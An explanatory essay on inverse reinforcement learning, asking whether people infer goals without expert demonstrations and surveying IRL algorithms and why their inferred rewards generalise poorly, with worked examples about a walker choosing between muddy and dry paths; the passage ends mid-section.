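# Do Humans Learn Reward Functions Without Expert Demonstrations, and What Does That Imply for Generalisation in Machine Learning?

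## What is the argument from human learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent is usually a person. For example, an engineer who cannot define good driving can still record good drivers. People also infer what others want, many times a day, but they rarely have anything like a set of expert recordings. The argument from human learning starts from this contrast and holds that IRL leaves out something people have. It links this gap to a known weakness of IRL, which is that its results often fail in situations the recordings did not cover.

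### Reward, policy and demonstration

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how desirable it is to an agent. For a driver, arriving on time might get a small positive number, running a red light a large negative one, and hitting a pedestrian a far larger negative one. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as braking or changing lanes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the system finds a policy by trial and error, keeping whatever brings more reward over time. Supplying the reward function is often the hard part. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, points out that anyone writing one for driving would have to list every behaviour that matters and then decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

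IRL works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward function. It takes demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by an agent pursuing the goal to be learned, and infers a reward function that would account for the behaviour. For example, from enough recorded drives, an IRL method estimates how heavily the driver weighs speed, comfort and other people's safety, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the estimate to train a car. An expert demonstration is one by an agent that the method assumes is optimal, or nearly so, at the task.

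According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 both to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain and to model how humans and animals learn. The comparison with people has therefore been part of the subject from the start. Ng and Russell wanted to learn the reward function, not just copy the policy, because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the method infers a driver's reward function correctly, for example, that function still applies on roads the driver never saw, whereas a policy copied from the driver is specific to the town where they drove.

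Inferring the right reward function from demonstrations is difficult because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that a driver always slows down outside a certain school, where there is also a speed camera. Recordings of this behaviour are equally consistent with a driver who cares about children and one who cares about fines. The two reward functions would lead to different speeds near a school without a camera, but the recordings provide no evidence for choosing between them.

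### Three things that "learning a reward function" can mean

When the learner is a person, the phrase covers three different achievements.

People can infer what someone else wants without wanting it themselves. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) asks the reader to imagine walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would at once move more carefully, because they would realise that somebody wants it to stay up. A footnote adds that some visitors might prefer to knock it down. Those visitors have made the same inference, since they know that knocking it down would count as destruction. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction through what it calls a loose analogy to psychopaths, who can understand other people's preferences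 without being moved by them.

People can also acquire an end, which means coming to value an outcome for itself and no longer only as a means. This need not involve anyone else's goal. For example, someone who starts drinking coffee to get through night shifts, and years later drinks decaf for the taste, has acquired an end.

The remaining achievement is setting oneself a goal. A man crossing a car park decides to reach the far side without stepping on a white line. He did not infer this goal from anyone else's behaviour, and he had no existing desire to avoid white lines. He made the goal up, and he will judge his crossing a success or a failure by it.

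A child can infer what an adult rewards without acquiring the adult's goal. Lindner and Shah pass on an anecdote about the young daughter of the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who swept some rubbish off the floor with a toy brush and put it in the bin. When her father praised her, she tipped the rubbish out again so that she could sweep it up and be praised a second time. She had learned what earned approval, but she had not come to want a clean floor, which was presumably what had pleased her father.

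The difference between inferring a reward function and adopting it is easy to miss in machine learning, because systems usually do both. An engineer builds the system to infer the driver's reward function and then act on it as its own. People have no such built-in link between the two, so evidence about how they infer other people's goals does not settle how they acquire their own.

### Four readings of "without expert demonstrations"

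"Without expert demonstrations" is also ambiguous. On the strongest reading, people need no demonstrations at all. The house of cards is one example, since the visitor did not watch anyone build it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that this person values not having a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The prediction is based on other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health and intact skin, rather than on any behaviour towards scorpions.

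A more modest claim is that people watch behaviour, but the behaviour need not be expert. Langley and colleagues describe an experiment by Liszkowski and others in which infants of 12 to 18 months watched an adult writing with a marker. The marker rolled off the table without the adult noticing, and the adult began to search for it at random. The infants pointed to the marker or fetched it. They understood what the adult wanted even though the random search was a poor demonstration of how to find the marker.

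*Learning from other minds*, a critique of reinforcement-learning models of social learning, argues that people draw flexible inferences from a single observation. This claim concerns how many demonstrations people need and leaves open how good those demonstrations must be, because the one person observed may well be an expert.

The final claim is that people learn without labels, since nobody tags the behaviour a baby sees with the goal it served. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reports that a neural network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes every day. This figure measures how much labelled data a network needs to learn to infer goals in general, starting from nothing. It doesn't measure how skilled the observed agents were,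 or describe the standard IRL problem, in which the method receives states and actions with no rewards attached (although an engineer who selects the recordings has, in effect, labelled them all as serving one task).

The claims about quantity and labels could both be true of a learner who only ever sees experts. The argument's contrast between people and standard IRL also requires evidence that people can learn reward functions from unskilled behaviour or without observing any behaviour.

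### The argument in steps

There seems to be no canonical statement of the argument. The version below is a reconstruction from partial statements by several authors.

1. Natural agents, people above all, learn goals without expert demonstrations.
2. Standard IRL needs expert demonstrations.
3. The reward functions that IRL infers from them carry over poorly to situations that the demonstrations did not cover.
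4. So learning from demonstrations lacks something that people have.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if the goals people learn generalise well, and do so because of how people learn them. Otherwise, people and machines might both generalise badly, or people might generalise well for some unrelated reason. De Font-Reaulx argues for the first of these conditions. Anyone's behaviour reveals only a fraction of what they care about, and a machine that serves them has to predict the rest. He calls this the value generalization problem and thinks people solve it routinely. For example, they can tell that others would hate a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

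Jara-Ettinger comes closest to making the whole argument. He holds that neural-network versions of IRL need vast amounts of labelled data and generalise badly to new tasks and environments, and he uses the arithmetic about infants to contrast this with human learning. He expects such problems because an action alone does not reveal how many rewards and costs influenced it. Someone walking to a café may want the coffee or the company of friends, and may pass up a better café further away because of a meeting. Jara-Ettinger concludes that effective IRL needs strong inductive biases (assumptions that a learner holds before it sees the data), in this case about what sorts of things people generally find rewarding and in which contexts. His objection concerns the volume of labelled data rather than the demonstrators' expertise, so it only partly supports the numbered argument.

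Lindner and Shah give a hedged version of the first premise when they remark that people seem to infer what others want without much explicit supervision. This observation motivates their algorithm, which infers preferences from the state in which people have left the world. They objected to existing methods largely because those methods required so much human input. Teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward from human feedback had taken 750 comparisons between video clips.

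Langley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They cite a proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that an observer who does not know how rational an agent is cannot work out its reward function from behaviour alone, however much of it they see. Yet people infer one another's preferences well enough, so they must be making assumptions of their own. Langley and colleagues propose identifying these assumptions from brain and behavioural data and building them into machines.

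De Font-Reaulx suggests another possible missing ingredient, an understanding of which values serve other values. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An IRL method may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, whereas a human observer understands that she wants to avoid flu and can use this to predict what else she will want.

None of these authors proposes abandoning IRL. Jara-Ettinger's central thesis is that human mind-reading can itself be formalised as IRL, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants in a scanner watched other agents, only some of whom shared their tastes in food, choose repeatedly among slot machines that paid out foods with hidden probabilities. In a comparison of formal models, IRL explained the participants' learning better than simple copying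 did. Because the participants had plenty of demonstrations, the result bears on how people use demonstrations, not on whether they can learn without them. It still suggests one reading of the argument's conclusion, which is that people may have an ingredient that IRL could incorporate. On that reading, the argument is against the usual way of engineering IRL, not against the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour.

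### What would count as evidence

An obvious way to test the premise about natural agents is to vary how much behaviour people see, and how competent it is, and then test what they infer. It is harder to decide how much of their earlier experience to count. Lindner and Shah argue that a visitor's care around the house of cards cannot come from past experience, since the visitor has presumably never met such a situation, nor from evolution, since hunter-gatherers did not come across card houses. This rules out experience of card houses, but every adult has long experience of things that take effort to make and of how their makers feel about them. Langley and colleagues cite a study of five-year-old twins that attributed differences in the ability to infer others' mental states more to environment than to genes, and other work linking this ability to having siblings and to hearing people talk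 about mental states. Someone who can infer a goal from one observation today may therefore be drawing on years of earlier ones. Different studies would be needed to test whether people also acquire ends, or set themselves goals, without an expert to follow.

The premise that standard IRL needs expert demonstrations is partly a matter of definition. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the goal of IRL as recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adopts the same convention but notes that researchers disagree on the scope of the terms. However, "needs" can mean either that a method assumes expertise or that it fails without it, and only experiments can establish the latter. Ng and Russell began with optimal behaviour and listed suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem. Four years later,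 Pieter Abbeel and Ng needed only near-optimal demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that actual demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. A method that recovers a usable reward from plainly unskilled behaviour, or from something other than demonstrations, would count against the premise.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a workable definition of generalisation as extending what the learner has inferred to states and actions absent from the demonstrations, and to new starting points. Researchers can test this by withholding some demonstrations and checking the learned policy against them. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that leading methods produce rewards that overfit and give little useful guidance in states the demonstrations missed. Whether this counts as generalising poorly depends on the comparison. Ng and Russell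 claimed that a reward function transfers better than a copied policy, which could be true even if it transfers worse than a human observer's understanding. The most telling experiment would show people and an IRL method the same demonstrations and then change the surroundings for both.

Testing the step to the conclusion requires adding the supposed human ingredient to a machine while holding the amount of data fixed. Research on predicting human choices between gambles shows why the amount matters. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition with 90 training problems, in which models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With a later set of over 10,000 problems, an unconstrained neural network outperformed every existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories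 could match the network, and it reached good performance with far less data. Predicting choices is not the same as inferring rewards, but the pattern could well recur. If it does, the human advantage would be a set of assumptions that makes up for scarce data, and a machine with enough data might not need them. Langley and colleagues allow for something like this in what they call a contrarian view, that language models gain the ability to infer others' mental states simply by growing larger, without help from cognitive science.

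## How does a machine infer a reward function from demonstrations?

An IRL method can infer a reward function only from the demonstrator's choices, so it has to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses, usually that they choose well. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from what they buy. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with one decision at a time, whereas IRL deals with sequences, in which an action may bring a reward only many steps later.

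The method also needs a model of the environment. In the classical set-up that *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, the learner knows every state, every available action and the probability that each action leads to each next state, and lacks only the reward function.

Suppose a walker crosses a park by one of two paths. The short path takes 4 steps and includes 2 muddy squares, while the long path takes 8 steps and is dry. An observer knows that the walker's reward falls by 1 for each step, and wants to find out how much further it falls for each muddy square.

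### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the set of all reward functions that would make it so. If the walker always takes the long path, this assumption implies that a muddy square costs at least 2, because the long path costs 8 and the short one costs 4 plus twice the cost of a muddy square.

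The general condition has the same form. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under its policy, with later rewards counting for less. When rewards attach to states, a policy is optimal if the action it picks in each state leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

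Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, and the sums run over all possible next states. V is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so each inequality is linear too, and a computer can solve the set by linear programming.

As with the driver outside the school, too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. The deduction for a muddy square could be 2, 3 or 3,000. If the observer did not know the deduction for a step either, a reward of zero everywhere would also fit, since every path would then be equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Alone, this rule would push the deduction for mud as high as the programmer allowed, so they limited the size of the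 rewards and added a penalty that favours small ones.

The assumption of optimality also rules out mistakes. If the walker takes the muddy path even once, both paths must be optimal, which is possible only if the penalty for a muddy square is exactly 2. A single mistake would therefore lead the machine to infer that a walker who strongly dislikes mud is indifferent between the paths.

### Matching feature counts

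Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the more modest goal of having the learner perform about as well as the demonstrator, whether or not it found the demonstrator's true reward function.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. The feature counts of a policy are the expected totals of each feature over time, again with later moments counting for less. The value of a policy is then simply its feature counts multiplied by the weights:

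value of policy = w · μ

where w is the list of weights and μ the list of feature counts. It follows that two policies with the same feature counts earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's counts therefore matches the demonstrator's performance without knowing what the demonstrator cares about.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the largest margin. It then uses standard reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection with the earlier policies, and finds new weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a negligible advantage. A mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then comes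 close to the demonstrator's feature counts.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they picked a policy by inspection, and each time it reproduced the demonstrated style. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 in the nice style and +0.23 in the nasty one. But Abbeel and Ng stressed that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

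Their method requires the demonstrator to be trying to maximise some reward, but not to do so optimally. Expertise still matters because the method only guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's. A learner that matches a poor driver's feature counts will drive about as poorly as that driver, as measured by the reward the driver was trying to maximise.

### Making better paths exponentially likelier

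Many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Out of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated counts, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the distribution that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has a simple form:

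P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of path)

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator can now make mistakes, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

To fit the weights, the algorithm makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, turns out to be a subtraction:

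gradient = demonstrated feature counts − learner's expected feature counts

Suppose the walker takes the long path on 7 days out of 10, and so crosses 0.6 muddy squares per walk on average. The algorithm starts with no penalty for mud, so it predicts the short path 98% of the time and 1.96 muddy squares per walk. The observed average minus the predicted one is −1.36. Because this is negative, the algorithm raises the penalty until its prediction also reaches 0.6, at about 2.4 per muddy square. The three muddy walks no longer force a tie between the paths, and they help determine how much the walker dislikes mud.

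Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest from their start and end points. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing IRL model. The gain over the competing IRL model was small but statistically significant. The result is better evidence about experienced drivers than about bad ones, because taxi drivers know their city and the researchers had discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy.

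### A probability for every reward function

The methods so far end with one reward function or one policy. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer, and computed a probability for each possible reward function instead. The learner starts with a prior, which records how plausible each reward function is before any observation. It then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, meaning the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have acted as observed. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the result is the posterior:

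P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The prior can encode background knowledge. For example, Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for problems in which most states have negligible reward, and another for problems in which a few goal states have high reward and the rest have little. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero.

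The assumption about expertise sits in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir made the demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option | reward) ∝ exp(β × value of option)

The parameter β, also written α, measures the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, so the learner can infer nothing. As β grows, the demonstrator approaches the perfect chooser that Ng and Russell assume.

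"Value" here means the reward that follows if the demonstrator takes an action and then acts optimally, so the formula applies to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show that their formula, which applies to whole paths, can give different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two separate later. The action formula gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, whereas the path formula gives each a third. The walker makes only one choice, at the fork, so the two formulas agree in his case.

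Take two hypotheses about him. Hypothesis A says that mud costs nothing, and hypothesis B says that each muddy square costs 3. Under A, the short path is worth −4 and the long path −8. With β = 0.5, the probability of the long path is

exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−2)) = 0.12

Under B, the short path is worth −4 − 6 = −10 and the long path is still worth −8, so the probability of the long path is

exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−5)) = 0.73

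If the observer starts from even odds and sees the walker take the long path once, the probability of B rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. A second long walk raises it to 0.97. Two observations are enough only because the observer began with two hypotheses and knew the rest of the walker's reward function.

The observer may have to act before it is certain of the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy is then the one that is optimal for the average reward function, weighted by the posterior. After one long walk, the average penalty for a muddy square is 0.86 × 3, or about 2.6. The short path then has a total penalty of about 9.2, compared with 8 for the long one, so a robot acting for the walker should take the long, dry path.

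### A clumsy demonstrator

Suppose that the walker does not mind mud, so A is true, but he is absent-minded and often drifts on to the long path. A β of 0.1 describes him well. He takes the long path on about 40% of his walks, although its penalty is twice as large. The observer doesn't know this and has to choose a value for β. The table gives the results of the same calculation for three values of β, starting from even odds each time.

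| β the observer assumes | P(long path) under A | P(long path) under B | P(B) after one long walk | P(B) after ten walks, four of them long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 |

With the correct β, one long walk is weak evidence, and ten typical walks move the observer's belief slightly towards the truth. With β = 2, a single absent-minded walk makes the observer almost certain that the walker hates mud, and six muddy walks out of ten do nothing to correct that belief.

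This happens because a high β makes large mistakes look far less likely than small ones. Under A, each of the four long walks is a mistake that wastes 4, for a total of 16. Under B, each of the six short walks is a mistake that wastes 2, for a total of 12. An observer who expects almost no waste therefore prefers B, even though the walker took the muddy path more often than not. More data makes the error worse. After a hundred walks in the same proportion, the observer with the correct β would put the probability of B at about 0.01, while the observer with β = 2 would be practically certain of B.

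Setting β too low does less harm. The observer treats deliberate choices as partly accidental, so it needs more of them to reach a conclusion.

Ramachandran and Amir did not encounter this sort of failure in their experiments, which used fairly competent demonstrators. One was a simulated agent that they stopped training just before it learned the optimal policy, and the other planned only slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. Their method recovered rewards from both more accurately than Ng and Russell's did. These results support the claim that Bayesian IRL tolerates imperfect demonstrators, but they provide little evidence about clumsy ones.

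An observer can also try to learn how the demonstrator behaves instead of fixing it in advance. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a Bayesian method that infers the agent's policy and preferences together, and reports accurate results even when the policy is suboptimal by those preferences. So IRL needs a roughly correct account of how good the demonstrator is and what sort of mistakes they make, but it does not strictly need an expert. β covers only random slips. If the walker always takes the long path because he has never noticed the short one, no positive β describes him, since a Boltzmann-rational walker with two options takes the better one at least half the time.

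### Why a reward was expected to transfer better than a copy

An alternative to inferring a reward function is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrator's recorded action in each state as correct and trains a policy to reproduce it. This requires no reward function, model of the environment or theory of how people choose. Brown University (2024) lecture slides list simplicity as its advantage and lack of robustness as its drawback, because the recordings cover few states and give the policy little information about what to do when conditions change.

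A policy combines what the agent wants with how its surroundings work. The walker's habit of taking the long path reflects both his dislike of mud and the layout of this park. Suppose B is true and the council paves one of the two muddy squares. The short path now has a total penalty of 4 + 3 = 7, so he should switch to it. A learner that had copied his old policy would keep taking the long path, but one that had inferred the penalty for mud would recalculate and switch, even if it had seen only one walk and still estimated the penalty at 2.6.

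New states need not be a serious problem either. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner probably only has to extend the reward function to cover them, whereas it would have to discard a learned policy if the new states were significant. Toussaint (2024) adds in *Inverse RL* that a learner with the reward function can outperform the demonstrator. For example, the walker takes the muddy path on 3 days out of 10, but a robot that maximises his inferred reward would take the dry path every day.

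Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares. Their IRL method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simple copying methods to approach the expert's performance. One of the copying methods repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. However, the IRL method also had a full model of how moves worked on the grid and information about which regions might carry rewards. The experiment shows that a reward function can guide a learner where demonstrations are missing, when the learner has a good model of the environment, but it did not test the learner on a different grid.

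Abbeel and Ng described the idea that rewards transfer better than policies as a presupposition of reinforcement learning. The argument for it depends on having inferred the right reward function, because a wrong one transfers just as easily. An observer who set β too high and concluded that the absent-minded walker hates mud would send him on needless detours in every park he visited. Matching feature counts does not prevent this, because its guarantee holds only in the surroundings where the demonstrations took place, and many reward functions that lead to the same behaviour there lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

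## Why do rewards inferred from demonstrations fail in new situations?

An inferred reward function can fit every demonstration and still rank outcomes wrongly in a new situation. One cause is ambiguity, where several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well and the method selects the wrong one. Another is overfitting, where a flexible reward function assigns high values to the places the demonstrator visited but gives no useful guidance elsewhere. The method may also use a wrong model of how the demonstrator plans, and so treat errors as preferences. These problems need different remedies. More recordings from the same place cannot resolve ambiguity, and they can make a wrong assumption about planning more damaging, as the example of the absent-minded walker showed.

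### Several rewards for the same walk

Suppose that the dry path in the walker's park is also lined with trees. The observer considers two explanations of his habits. Either he dislikes mud, at a cost of 3 per muddy square, and is indifferent to trees, or he does not mind mud but likes trees, and the trees on the path are worth 6 to him in total. With β = 0.5 as before, the two explanations give these results:

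| Where the trees are | What he cares about | Short, muddy path | Long, dry path | P(long path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry path | Dislikes mud | −10 | −8 | 0.73 |
| Dry path | Likes trees | −4 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Muddy path | Dislikes mud | −10 | −8 | 0.73 |
| Muddy path | Likes trees | +2 | −8 | 0.007 |

While the trees stand on the dry path, that path is better by 2 under both explanations. Every walk is therefore equally likely under both, so an observer who starts with even odds still has even odds after a thousand walks. If the trees stood on the muddy path, the two rewards would lead to opposite routes. A robot that wrongly believed the walker loved trees would take him through the mud, at a loss of 2. A robot that wrongly believed he disliked mud would take him the long way round, at a loss of 10.

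These explanations are the ends of a range. If each muddy square carries a penalty of m and the trees are worth t in total, every combination with 2m + t = 6 predicts the same behaviour, such as a penalty of 1.5 per muddy square and trees worth 3. Researchers call all the reward functions consistent with the behaviour the feasible set. Knowing the demonstrator's policy exactly does not narrow this set to a single reward function, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged in every park. The problem comes from reward functions that predict the same route in the park where the observer watched but different routes in the next one.

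### Rewards that have absorbed the layout

Mud and trees are at least different things that a person might care about. A less obvious source of ambiguity is the timing of rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that raising the reward now and lowering it by a matching amount at the next step leaves the best policy unchanged. This operation is potential shaping. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

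shaped reward = original reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives there and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole journey, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the journey starts and ends, so every route between the same two gates gains or loses the same amount.

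For the walker who dislikes mud, we can ignore discounting and set the potential of each square to the total reward still to come from there by the best route. After shaping, the reward for a whole path is applied at the turn on to it. Turning on to the muddy path has a penalty of 2, the amount by which that path is worse, and every other move has a reward of 0. This shaped reward predicts his behaviour in the park perfectly, but it now depends on the park's layout and not on mud. If the council swaps the two paths, so that the turn that used to lead to the mud now leads to the dry path, that turn still has a penalty of 2. A robot maximising the shaped reward would avoid the dry path and walk him through the mud.

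Shaping would be harmless in a new park if the potentials always followed the squares the walker actually reached. The difficulty arises when a method attaches rewards to pairs of states and actions, because it then has to build in the next states that it expects each action to lead to. Rolland and colleagues give the general formula, which they take from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

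In this formula, π is the expert's policy, λ is the weight the expert puts on varying their actions, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ in the training environment. For any function v, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal, so a single expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined, or 100 numbers on a grid of 100 squares. Because T appears in the formula, a wrong choice of v makes the inferred reward depend on the layout of the training environment.

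A common precaution is to make the reward depend only on the state, so that the method cannot penalise turning. *BC-IRL* takes this approach and cites earlier work by Fu and colleagues as showing that such rewards generalise better. This restriction does not help the method separate mud from trees, since both are properties of the squares.

### Watching in more than one place

By watching the walker in a second park, an observer can learn whether he dislikes mud or likes trees, which a thousand walks in the first park could not reveal. Suppose the trees in the second park stand on the muddy path, and the walker takes the long path. After that one walk, the probability that he dislikes mud rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If the observer knows exactly how often the walker takes the long path in each park, the first park gives 2m + t = 6 and the second gives 2m − t = 6, so the only solution is m = 3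 and t = 0.

Rolland and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. Two experts share a reward function but act in environments with different transition probabilities, or discount the future at different rates. The formula above gives one expression for the reward from each expert. Setting the two equal produces a system of linear equations in the two functions v, with 2N unknowns for N states. The observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix of this system has rank 2N − 1, which means the equations leave only one number undetermined. The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an engineer who knows these can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

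In one simulation, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid, and its moves went in an unintended direction with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The reward recovered from the two experts differed from the true one only by a constant. Changing only the discount factor, instead of the environment, also worked.

For some problems, however, no number of experts is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments that contain an exogenous variable, which changes over time regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. The walker may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but his choice of path does not reveal which, because he cannot change the weather. This missing information is often irrelevant, because a mistake about it would matter only if a robot could change the weather.

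Rolland and colleagues therefore accept a partly identified reward. They show that the experts' demonstrations are enough for a new environment if watching another expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a windy grid where each expert faced a different distribution of wind directions. After four experts, the reward was still ambiguous, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a wind distribution that none of the experts had met. In a simulated investment problem, demonstrations from two experts were likewise not enough to identify the firm's reward function, but any reward that fitted both experts was good enough to predict an expert's behaviour in a third, much more volatile market. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, they could identify it exactly.

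These guarantees depend on experts who share one reward function and maximise it according to a known formula, in small environments whose transition probabilities are known or closely estimated. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model and that needing experts in sufficiently different environments is a limitation. They suggest that one expert whose environment changes over time could replace several. This may be more realistic for human demonstrators, since two drivers in different towns may well care about different things.

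### Choosing among the rewards that remain

An engineer with recordings from only one environment needs some other rule for choosing a reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by the rule they use. Some methods take any reward in the set, which works only if they happen to pick a good one. Others choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest, including Bayesian IRL, minimise the average loss across the set.

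With the trees on the muddy path, an arbitrary choice could send the walker either way. The rule based on the worst loss favours the short path because it can lose at most 2, while the long one can lose 10. Averaging evenly over the range of explanations gives a penalty of 1.5 per muddy square and trees worth 3. The short path then totals −4 and the long one −8, so averaging also favours the short path.

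"Evenly" hides an assumption, though. Bayesian methods often treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally plausible, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose priors under which every policy is equally likely, and then calculate the average of the feasible set, which they call the reward centroid. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator it is, after rescaling:

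centroid reward (s, a) = log [ π(a | s) / π(most likely action | s) ]

The demonstrator's most common action in each state scores 0, and rarer actions score lower. For the walker in the original park, taking the long path scores 0, taking the muddy path scores log(0.27/0.73) = −1, and everything else scores 0. Apart from a factor of two, this is the shaped reward that had the park's layout built into it. A robot maximising it would take the long path again even if the trees were somewhere else. The average over mud and trees led to the opposite choice because it was calculated on the assumption that only those two features mattered to the walker. Without some such assumption, a robot maximising the average reward would just repeat what the walker did.

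Lazzati and Metelli observe this tendency themselves. In one simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new environment reversed the arrow actions, so the action for "right" moved the agent left. The policy based on the centroid still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. If the expert had been heading for a particular square, repeating those actions would lead away from it. In the original environment, a policy that maximises the centroid is guaranteed to maximise the expert's true reward too, provided the assumed model of the expert is right. The method is a defensible default when there is no other information, but the simulations give little reason to think that it recovers the expert's goal.

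### Overfitting to the demonstrations

Ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data and perfect computation, whereas overfitting depends on how flexible the reward function is and how the method trains it. The maximum-entropy method described earlier raises the reward for features that are more common in the demonstrations than in the learner's own behaviour. If the only features are mud and trees, raising the value of trees on one path raises it everywhere. But if the reward is a neural network that takes the agent's position as input, the method can raise the reward at the demonstrated positions and leave it low elsewhere.

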